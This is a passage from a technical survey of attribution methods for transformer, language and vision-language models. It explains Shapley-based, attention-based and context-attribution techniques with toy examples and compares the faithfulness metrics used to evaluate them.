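In the toy review, the formula weights the six partial reviews equally, so KernelSHAP differs from the LIME fit above only in having to match the model's output on the empty and full reviews. This changes the scores from 1.96, −0.21 and −0.71 to 2.11, −0.06 and −0.56.

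| Method | superb | acting | overall | Runs for *n* parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.83 | −0.5 | −0.5 | *n* + 1 |
| RISE | 2.38 | 1.29 | 1.04 | one per sampled mask |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.96 | −0.21 | −0.71 | one per sampled combination |
| Exact Shapley values | 2.11 | −0.06 | −0.56 | 2ⁿ |
| KernelSHAP | 2.11 | −0.06 | −0.56 | one per sampled combination |

### When the model's answers are random

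Language models usually pick each word at random from their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Naudot and colleagues examined how this affects Shapley values. The formula uses the output for each partial input several times, with plus and minus signs that cancel when the Shapley values are added up. If the program runs the model again each time, the outputs may differ and no longer cancel. For example, if "superb acting" gave 2.3 when scoring those two words but 2 when scoring "overall", the Shapley values would add up to 1.6 instead of 1.5.

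They run the model once per combination and store the result. This guarantees that the scores add up, and it reduces the number of runs from about *n* × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. They acknowledge that it also makes the model look less random than it is. A faster variant computes Shapley values only within a window of *w* neighbouring parts and slides the window along the input. It needs about 2ʷ × (*n* − *w* + 1) runs, but the scores may not add up, and interchangeable parts can get different scores.

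Naudot and colleagues also prove that when answers are random, a part with no effect still gets a score of 0, but only if the measured outputs with and without it happen to match every time. In practice, a word the model ignores will usually get a non-zero score, even if the results are stored, because the two answers come from separate random draws.

They tested the variants by asking GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis based on four to ten symptoms. The output was the similarity between the answer to a partial list of symptoms and the answer to the full list. Scores from stored answers stayed closest to those from fresh answers, while leave-one-out scores varied much more with the number of symptoms. When token probabilities are available, explaining a probability instead of a sampled answer avoids the problem altogether.

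### What takes the place of a missing part

A computer-vision model needs a value for every pixel, so removing a patch means replacing it with something else. Words can be deleted outright, but this moves the later words to new positions and can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". A mask token keeps the positions and marks that a word is there. An infilling model fills the gap with words that fit the context.

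These ways of removing a word measure different things. Deletion shows what the model would predict if the word weren't in the text. A mask token shows how knowing which word is there changes the prediction. Infilling shows what the word adds beyond what one could guess from the rest of the text.

In the toy review, the choice of replacement matters about as much as the choice between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. The mask token has an attention score of 0 and a value of 1, as it did for Integrated Gradients. Each cell lists the scores of "superb", "acting" and "overall".

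| Treatment of a missing word | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.83, −0.5, −0.5 | 2.11, −0.06, −0.56 |
| Replaced by the mask token | 0.75, −0.17, −0.25 | 0.88, −0.08, −0.29 |
| Keeps its attention weight, value set to 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

In the last row, removing one word doesn't affect what the others contribute, so the order of removal makes no difference and the two methods agree. With the mask token, the Shapley values match Integrated Gradients to two decimals, though they need not agree in general.

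Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing missing features regardless of the rest of the input and replacing them with values that are likely given the rest. They note that the two give the same Shapley values only if the features are statistically independent, which words and neighbouring patches never are. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the second word is "Francisco" and 0 otherwise, and the input is "San Francisco". With a fixed replacement, "San" gets a Shapley value of 0. But if an infilling model guesses "Francisco" half the time when it sees "San" and never when it doesn't, the average output with only "San" kept is 0.5. "San" then gets a Shapley value of 0.25 and "Francisco" gets 0.75. "San" gets credit because it helps to predict "Francisco", even though the model being explained never uses it.

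Filling the removed part of an image with a constant colour creates edges that the model may treat as evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Blurring therefore tests whether the model needs the fine detail, whereas a grey patch tests whether it needs anything in that area.

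### Intervening inside the transformer

With a transformer, we can also leave a token in the input and reduce other positions' attention to it. *AtMan* does this one token at a time. In every layer and head, it multiplies the attention scores for that token by 1 − *f* before the softmax, with *f* = 0.9, and measures how much worse the model predicts a chosen output. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect on predicting "fries".

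An image often repeats the same information in several patches, so suppressing one may have little effect. For images, AtMan also suppresses patches whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the chosen patch, in proportion to their similarity. AtMan needs one model run per token and one for the unmodified input.

On questions about text passages, AtMan's scores had an average precision of 73.7% against the marked answers, compared with 72.7% for Chefer and colleagues' first method and 49.5% for Integrated Gradients. For objects in photographs, average precision against their outlines was 65.5% for AtMan, 60.5% for Integrated Gradients and 58.3% for Chefer and colleagues' method. Both tests measure plausibility. AtMan's practical advantage is that it needs little more memory than an ordinary run, whereas gradient methods need more than twice as much. But it took between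 one and three seconds to explain an image with 144 tokens, about ten times as long as Chefer and colleagues' method.

Because AtMan multiplies attention scores, it can't suppress a token whose score is 0. In the toy head, "superb" is the most important word, but its score is 0, and 0.1 × 0 is still 0. Adding 2 to all three attention scores would leave the attention weights and the output unchanged. But AtMan would then cut the score of "superb" from 2 to 0.2, and the output would fall from 1.5 to 0.84. So two models that compute the same function can get different AtMan scores. Multiplying a negative attention score by 0.1 also increases the attention the token receives, instead of reducing it.

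Value zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads of a layer, recomputes the layer's output at another position and uses cosine distance to measure the change in the output vector's direction. The attention weights stay fixed, so the method avoids the shift in attention that deleting a token causes. Unlike the norm-based scores of Kobayashi and colleagues, it also includes the effects of the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward block.

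One test of value zeroing used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" shows that the missing word is "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, so it must have used these cue words. Value zeroing gave them more weight than the other layer-by-layer methods, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Value zeroing measures how much one token affects another token's vector in one layer, so it is not class-specific and doesn't show whether the effect raised or lowered a particular logit.

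### Do vision-language models use the image?

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, applied Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. Such a model may say that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are, whatever the picture shows. To detect this, they defined the value of a set of tokens by how close it brings the model's answer to the one it gives without the image:

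*v*(*S*) = *D*(text-only, none) − *D*(text-only, *S*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. "None" is the answer with neither the image nor the question tokens, and *S* is the answer with only the tokens in *S*. A positive Shapley value means that a token moves the answer closer to the text-only one. They combined the average scores of the question tokens and the image regions into a single index, which is high when the text moves the answer towards the text-only one and the image doesn't move it away.

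They tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense, asking whether a statement about each picture was true. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest index and 15% in the tenth with the highest. Over all 7,578 cases, the index had a rank correlation of −0.57 with correctness. Much of this correlation follows from the choice of test. The questions have only two answers and the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a model that moves away from it will usually be right, and one could measure that movement without Shapley values. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the index was much worse at identifying the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B, ranking a wrong answer above a correct one 63% and 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

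Adding the index as a penalty when fine-tuning eight models raised accuracy on the contradictory pictures by an average of 4.5 percentage points, compared with the same training without the penalty. Seven of the eight improved.

The standard KernelSHAP calculation used 1,500 runs of the large model and took 23 seconds per question. A small network trained to predict the Shapley values needed two runs of the large model and took 0.13 seconds. The index computed from its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the standard index, but so did the index from KernelSHAP with 200 runs. Because the index averages over many tokens, these correlations don't show that the individual token scores are equally accurate.

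Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also compared six ways of hiding tokens, using 100 questions and Qwen3-VL-4B. If hiding the image works, the model should answer as if there were no image. Blocking all attention to the image tokens came closest, with a divergence of 0.37 from the text-only answer. Replacing the tokens' embeddings gave about 1.4, and using black, grey or blurred images gave 2.7 to 3.3. Even a black image is input that the model can respond to. The average index varied from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the replacement, but all six methods ranked the questions in nearly the same order.

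### Searching for a small set that is enough

One can also look for a small set of parts that produces the prediction by itself, rather than score every part. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 64 regions and searches for the eight or ten that give the highest probability of a chosen answer when the model sees only those. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions, too many to try them all.

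TRACE first tests 32 random sets of regions, each of the required size. It keeps the best seven, raises the probability of drawing the regions that occur often in them, and tests 32 new sets. After five rounds, or 160 runs, it returns the best set tested. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that helps most at that point, takes about 4,100 runs to rank all 64 regions. It can also miss regions that only help in combination.

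Gu and colleagues tried this on questions where two vision-language models had misjudged whether an object was present. Showing the models only the ten selected regions corrected 94% of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96% of those of LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The greedy search corrected 99% for both models, but it was not limited to ten regions.

These corrections show that some part of the image leads the model to the right answer, but they don't show what caused the wrong one. If a model wrongly reports a dog, hiding most of the picture may change its answer to "no". The search also seeks the highest probability rather than the model's original output. In the toy review, the best single word is "superb", which gives an output of 4 by itself, well above the 1.5 to be explained.

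The selected regions also depend on how many are requested. On 100 photographs, only 37% of the top eight regions from a search for 16 also appeared in a search for eight, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Some of this difference may come from the randomness of the search. But an image can contain several sets of regions that are each enough for the prediction, so a region that TRACE leaves out may still affect the prediction.

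## How are long generated answers explained?

A classifier makes one decision, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The methods in the previous sections explain a single number. A long answer has several numbers that could be explained, and the choice among them determines what we can learn from the attribution.

### Choosing the output to explain

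The narrowest target is the logit of one token in the answer. A broader one is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens *r*:

log *p*(answer) = Σ log *p*(*rₜ* | prompt, *r*₁ … *rₜ₋₁*)

To calculate an answer's probability, a program feeds the original answer back into the model and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. Because the answer stays fixed, the program can compare the probabilities of the same tokens before and after it changes the prompt. A prompt word scores highly if it made the answer as a whole more likely, including its tone and opening phrase. To explain a single claim, a user can include only that claim's tokens in the calculation.

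Both targets mix several reasons for choosing a token. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, observed that ordinary scores usually favour the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word does call for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit as well. They therefore explain the difference between the logits of the predicted token and an alternative, called the foil:

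contrastive input × gradient = *xᵢ* · ∂(*y*_target − *y*_foil)/∂*xᵢ*

With "crying" as the foil, "dog" favours "barking". With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does.

For input × gradient and for leave-one-out scores, the contrastive score is the ordinary score for the target minus that for the foil. In the toy review, multiplying weights by values gives 1, 0.5 and 0 for the "positive" logit and −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the "negative" one, so the contrastive scores are 1.5, 0 and 0. "Acting" scores 0 because it raises both logits equally.

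Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "themselves" and "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". These scores generally ranked the word that determines the correct form ("teenagers") higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the prediction. This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, since GPT-2 may rely on other words. The user also has to choose a foil. Each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary could give a different explanation, but in practice many give similar ones. When Yin and Neubig grouped foils by their explanations, the alternatives to "he" included a cluster of female pronouns.

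Other methods explain each token of the answer separately and combine the results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduced one called Grad-ELLM. At each step, it computes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to an attention block's output. It multiplies this gradient by each input token's value vector and by a token weight, sets negative results to zero and combines the results across layers. The token weights are the query-key products, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Grad-ELLM uses these instead of the attention weights, which often concentrate on a few tokens.

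In the toy head, the rescaled weights are 0, 1 and 0, so Grad-ELLM would score "superb" 0 and "acting" 1. The token with the lowest query-key product gets a score of 0 from that layer, however large its value. In a model with many layers, the others may compensate.

### Which sentences of the context mattered?

Users often give a language model documents to work from and want to know which passages led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding these passages context attribution, and distinguishes passages that caused the statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the misread sentence caused the claim even though no passage supports it.

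ContextCite, their method, scores each sentence of the context in four steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model and record the probability *p* of the original statement.
3. Convert it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
4. After repeating this many times, fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

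This method resembles LIME with sentences as the parts. It fits the coefficients using LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values and so sets most of them to zero. Ordinary regression can't determine more coefficients than it has observations, but LASSO can if only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which mattered.

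Random deletion also handles repetition better than leave-one-out, which gives two sentences a score of 0 each if they state the same fact. Suppose the log-odds are 3 if at least one of the two sentences is present and −3 otherwise. Across random combinations, the log-odds average 3 with a given sentence and 0 without it, so a linear fit without the penalty gives each sentence a score of 3. However, the fit overestimates the output for the full context, as LIME's did for the toy review, predicting log-odds of 4.5 instead of 3.

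Cohen-Wang and colleagues score such methods in two ways. First, they remove the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the statement falls. Second, they remove random sets of sentences, add up the scores of those that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out scores. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

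Attribution methods do better on tests that resemble how they work. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out scores. On questions about Wikipedia articles with Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top sentence lowered the answer's log-probability by 99.8, against 61.7 for ContextCite's, while ContextCite had the slightly higher LDS (0.96 against 0.94). AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one sentence, which is what the first test measures, and ContextCite is fitted to random removals, which LDS also uses.

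### When the model already knows the fact

If a model learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it from the input may hardly change the answer. The sentence then scores close to zero, just like an irrelevant one.

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from three passages in that collection and three from another that they had not used for fine-tuning. They then applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods before and after fine-tuning. The passage rankings from before and after agreed only moderately, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. For the three methods that use the probability of the response, the scores also tended to fall after fine-tuning.

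They next tried to tell from the scores which passages came from the fine-tuning collection, assuming that removing a known passage has little effect. This worked no better than guessing, with at best 52% correct where chance is 50%.

Trinh and colleagues call the attributions unfaithful because they expect a passage that supports the answer to keep its score after fine-tuning. This standard differs from faithfulness to the model's behaviour. If the fine-tuned model no longer needs a passage, a lower score describes the model correctly. Failure on the second test is also unsurprising, because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context. Removing a passage from either collection should therefore have had little effect.

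The study shows that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it is relevant but the model can answer without it. Tests based on removal can't reveal this ambiguity because they measure the same small effect. Running the model with no context often distinguishes the two cases. If the answer stays the same, a low score doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

### Influence through intermediate reasoning

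Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, so a prompt word may affect the answer mainly through the reasoning. Suppose the word contributes 0.5 to a reasoning token, that token contributes 0.8 to the answer, and the word also contributes 0.1 to the answer directly. The word's indirect contribution is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its total contribution is 0.5. A method that counts only direct contributions measures only 0.1, a fifth of the total.

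With 20 reasoning tokens between the word and the answer, there are over a million possible paths. Matrix algebra can add them all at once. If *W* contains the direct contribution of every token to every later one, the entries of *W*² are the totals over all two-step paths, those of *W*³ over all three-step paths, and so on:

total = *W* + *W*² + *W*³ + … = (*I* − *W*)⁻¹ − *I*

The sum is finite because tokens can influence only later tokens.

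*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. For each pair of tokens, VTRACE takes the earlier token's weighted value vector and subtracts the average for that token's type (image or text). It measures how far the result points in the same direction as the attention block's whole output at the later token. It sets negative scores to zero and averages over layers to get *W*.

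Before adding up the paths, VTRACE divides *W* by its largest entry and multiplies each step by a factor *γ*. The example above used *γ* = 1 and skipped the division. Dividing by 0.8 changes the direct contribution to 0.125 and the indirect to 0.625, so the indirect share rises from 80% to 83%. The scores therefore show relative importance and don't add up to the output. In one photograph, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd when VTRACE counted all paths.

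Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods rank text far above image patches, even for questions about the image. To correct this, VTRACE masks the image alone, the text alone and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. If it falls by 2, 5 and 6, the Shapley value of the image is (2 + 6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and that of the text is (5 + 6 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so the image gets a quarter of the credit. If the image scores add up to 1 and the text scores to 9, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 3 so that the image scores make up a quarter of the total.

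The table shows the effect of removing one part of VTRACE at a time. Insertion restores tokens from the highest score down, and deletion removes them in the same order. Higher insertion values and lower deletion values are better.

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
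| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rebalancing | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Indirect paths account for most of the improvement, while the correction between image and text adds little. On six sets of visual questions, VTRACE beat all seven earlier methods in the comparison, including AttnLRP and attention rollout. It takes a median of 0.26 seconds to explain a complete response.

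However, VTRACE and these tests keep the written reasoning fixed. Changing the prompt can still alter the hidden vectors at the reasoning tokens, but it can't make the model write different reasoning. If removing a patch would have led the model to different reasoning, the scores may miss much of the patch's importance.

Conversations in which a model uses tools raise a similar problem on a larger scale. In one airline conversation, an assistant promised a full insurance refund. Ordinary attribution pointed to the previous turn, which only confirmed the cancellation, but the promise depended on the customer's health reason and a database record that an earlier turn had combined. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) finds the three most relevant earlier turns, then explains each of them the same way until it reaches what the user wrote. Across four models, this raised the share of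 original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

Those figures measure agreement with source graphs that other language models made and people partly checked. They don't show that changing a source would have changed the answer. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 also wrote the conversations, but Tang and colleagues computed the attributions with other models. The results for that dataset trace where information appeared in the text, but they aren't evidence of how GPT-4.1 used it.

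### Adding curvature

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measures in one score for each input token:

score = *M* × (½*S* + ½*K*)

*M* is the token's share of attention rollout to the predicted position, weighted by the length of its value vectors. *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the token. *S* measures the curvature of the log-probability with respect to the embeddings, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives).

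Curvature can reveal an influence that the gradient misses. For example, *x*² has a slope of 0 at *x* = 0 but a second derivative of 2. However, curvature doesn't solve saturation. In the earlier example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, both derivatives are 0 at *x* = 2. Even in Pramanik and colleagues' example, log(1 + exp(*z*)) at very negative *z*, the second derivative is about as tiny as the first. In such cases, only the masking term *K* can help.

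*K* also isn't specific to the predicted token, because it rises whenever masking shifts probability between any tokens. Since all three measures are positive, HETA can't show evidence against a prediction. For an answer of several tokens, HETA adds up the scores for each token, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

For 2,048 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full Hessian would have about 70 trillion entries. HETA instead estimates *S* by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require storing it. Two approximations reduce the cost further. One processes the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, and the other keeps only the 64 main directions of curvature. Pramanik and colleagues timed 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens twice:

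| Version | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 1,230 s | 1,280 s |
| Windows | 690 s | 690 s |
| Windows and 64 directions | 580 s | 610 s |

These times are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which masks every token separately. In the second test, that means running GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, about 2,000 times per input. Even at the peak speed of the graphics processor used, this would take more than a minute, not the reported 1.3 seconds. The timed version presumably takes another shortcut.

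The accuracy results need similar caution. On one dataset, HETA scored 10.3 on a soft deletion test, and the best alternative scored 2.05. But Huang and Chan show that results on such tests also depend on the average size of a method's attribution scores. On an ordinary deletion test with the same data and model, HETA led the next method by only 0.60 to 0.59. Another test used paragraphs that joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer. Its metric is the share of attribution on the relevant words, as labelled by GPT-4o and GPT-5, minus the share on the story. This difference can't exceed 1 when attribution scores are positive, yet the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10.

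When Yuan and colleagues ranked only image tokens, HETA did worse than attention rollout on all six sets of questions, in both insertion and deletion tests. HETA was designed for text, so this result doesn't settle how well it works on text, but it doesn't support a large general advantage.

### Which parts of an image led to which words?

For a generated caption, a user may want to know where the model saw the cat or why it wrote "bananas". EAGLE, from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, answers such questions using only the model's output probabilities. It divides the image into regions of similar colour and rates a set of regions *S* by adding two numbers for each chosen word or token:

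- **Insight:** the token's probability when the model sees only *S*.
- **Necessity:** 1 minus its probability when the model sees everything except *S*.

If "cat" has a probability of 0.8 with only *S* visible and 0.3 with *S* hidden, the set scores 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.5. EAGLE ranks the regions by greedy search, the slower alternative to TRACE described in the previous section. At each step, it adds the region that raises this score most.

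The same search shows whether a token depends on the image or mainly on the preceding text. EAGLE records the token's probability as each region appears and adds up how far each value lies above the lowest. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 give an influence score of 0.3, although the first and last are equal. A token that stays at 0.95 throughout scores 0, as might happen with the second half of "perched" once the model has written the first. The score measures how much the probability varies, so it doesn't show whether the full image made the token more likely.

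Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods. These are the results for whole captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47 GB | 22 s |
| iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 97 GB | 63 s |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 18 GB | 436 s |

EAGLE needs much less memory because it computes no gradients, but it takes 7 to 20 times as long. It does better on the insertion and deletion tests partly because it searches directly for a ranking that scores well on them. Adding up its insight scores as regions appear gives the insertion result, and adding up its necessity scores gives 1 minus the deletion result, apart from scaling. This is legitimate if the user wants to know which regions are sufficient or necessary, but the tests are not independent evidence that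 the ranking is right.

A faster approach multiplies the hidden vector of each image token by the model's final matrix, as if the model were about to write a word at that position. The logits for "cat" at all these positions form a heatmap. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, found that such heatmaps share patterns with those of earlier words in the answer. They average heatmaps from several resized or padded copies of the image, then subtract the part predictable from a combined heatmap of the earlier words. On Qwen2-VL-2B, this raised a measure of overlap with object outlines from 39.1 to 44.5. The heatmaps show where the model holds information related to "cat", but the model may not have used all of it when writing the word.

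## How is faithfulness measured?

The results quoted so far come from many different tests, and a method that ranks high on one can rank low on another. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Most measures of faithfulness involve removing or replacing part of the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

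### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens in order from highest score to lowest and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the tokens in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually report the area under each test's output curve, which for evenly spaced steps is roughly the average output.

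The toy review gives these curves for three possible rankings of its words:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, acting, overall | 1.5, 0.67, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0, 4, 2, 1.5 | 1.88 |
| superb, overall, acting | 1.5, 0.67, 1, 0 | 0.79 | 0, 4, 2, 1.5 | 1.88 |
| acting, superb, overall | 1.5, 2, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0, 1, 2, 1.5 | 1.13 |

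Both tests favour rankings that put "superb" first. The deletion test separates the top two rankings, but the other test doesn't, because "superb" with either of the other words gives an output of 2. Both tests depend only on the order of the scores. The products of weight and value (1, 0.5 and 0) and the Shapley values (2.11, −0.06 and −0.56) rank the words identically, so they get identical results, although they differ on whether "acting" supports the prediction.

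A common variant, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the fall in the output instead of the output itself:

AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k* tokens)], for *k* = 0 to *L*

For the best ranking in the table, this is 1.5 − 0.54 = 0.96.

### Testing a selected set of tokens

Some explanations only mark a set of tokens *R* as important, without ranking them. Two measures from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text models, test such a set:

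comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

Here *f* is normally the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should lower the output, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone should keep the output high. To test a list of scores, one takes the *k* highest-scoring tokens as *R*.

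In the toy review, "superb" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.83 and a sufficiency of −2.5. Adding "acting" improves comprehensiveness to 1.5 but worsens sufficiency to −0.5, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether "acting" belongs in the explanation. Sets also score better on sufficiency when they push the output far above its original value. Keeping only "superb", for example, raises the output from 1.5 to 4.

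Metric names vary between papers. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the *least* important pixels first, where lower values are better.

### Comparing scores with measured effects

Other measures use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Infidelity treats an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will fall, and averages the squared error over many changes *I* to the input:

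infidelity = average of (*φ*·*I* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])²

When the changes simply remove tokens, *φ*·*I* is the sum of the removed tokens' scores. Faithfulness correlation compares the same two quantities over random sets *S* of a fixed size:

faithfulness correlation = corr(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*), Σ *φᵢ* for *i* in *S*)

Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but usually makes infidelity much worse.

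If we remove one word at a time from the toy review, leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of 0 by definition. The products of weight and value have an infidelity of 0.43 and a correlation of 0.87. But if we remove two words at a time, the scores with zero infidelity are 2.25, −0.75 and −1.75. The scores with zero infidelity therefore depend on the set of removals.

Wu and colleagues proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) because deletion curves mix the effects of different pixels. By the time a test removes the lowest-scoring pixels, it has already removed all the others. In one ImageNet example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered a ViT's confidence by more than 0.9, even when the ranking was random, so the rest of the curve could hardly change.

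SaCo sorts the pixels by score into *K* groups of equal size and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. It then compares every pair of groups, where *sᵢ* is the total score of group *i* and *sᵢ* ≥ *sⱼ*:

SaCo = Σ ±(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*) / Σ |*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*|

The sign is positive if removing group *i* lowers the output at least as much as removing group *j*, and negative otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the toy review, with each word as its own group, the attention weights get a SaCo of 0. "Acting" has more weight than "superb" but a smaller effect, which contributes −0.25. It also has more weight than "overall" and an equal effect, which contributes +0.25.

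Across three image datasets and three vision transformers, random scores had a SaCo close to 0, as expected from its formula. On older measures, random scores sometimes beat published methods. Among attention-based methods on ImageNet, SaCo was 0.18 for last-layer attention, 0.25 for attention rollout, 0.38 for last-layer attention with gradients, and 0.46 for attention with gradients across all layers.

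SaCo still depends on the number of groups, *K*. When Wu and colleagues raised *K* from 5 to 20, the score of Chefer and colleagues' first method fell from 0.57 to 0.29, below that of another attention-based method, ATTCAT, which rose from 0.32 to 0.36. Because SaCo removes one group at a time, it also shares the weakness of leave-one-out scores. It penalises an attribution for giving high scores to two groups of pixels when either group alone is enough for the prediction.

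### Should attention adjust when a token goes?

In the toy head, deleting "acting" raises the output to 2 if we recompute the attention weights. If we hold the weights at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and remove only the word's value, the output falls to 1. So the test supports a negative score for "acting" with the first kind of deletion and a positive score with the second.

The infidelity results also swap places:

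| Attribution (superb, acting, overall) | Attention recomputed | Attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0.83, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Weight × value: 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.43 | 0 |

Huang and Chan ran both versions on full language models, using a removal test described below. With Llama-3.1-8B and recomputed attention, their own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first of nine on the test's version of comprehensiveness, and value zeroing ranked eighth, behind random scores. With attention held fixed, value zeroing ranked first and Grad-ELLM seventh. Value zeroing also holds attention fixed when it computes its scores, which probably explains much of its gain. With Mistral-7B, Grad-ELLM ranked first in both versions, so the effect depends on the model.

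Recomputing attention is suitable for studying the effects of deleting parts of the input, while holding it fixed is suitable for studying how the transformer produced its original output. But holding attention fixed also creates an unnatural condition, because the attention weights no longer match the input, which never happens in normal use.

### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues showed that eight established measures, including most of those above, have the same structure. Each makes three choices:

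- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to set against the original. Comprehensiveness uses one, and faithfulness correlation uses many random ones.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a good response from the model. Infidelity asks for the predicted change, AOPC for a large fall, and sufficiency for a high remaining output.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results. Most measures take an average, and faithfulness correlation takes a correlation.

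They also constructed an example in which these choices reverse the result. A model takes four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
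|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

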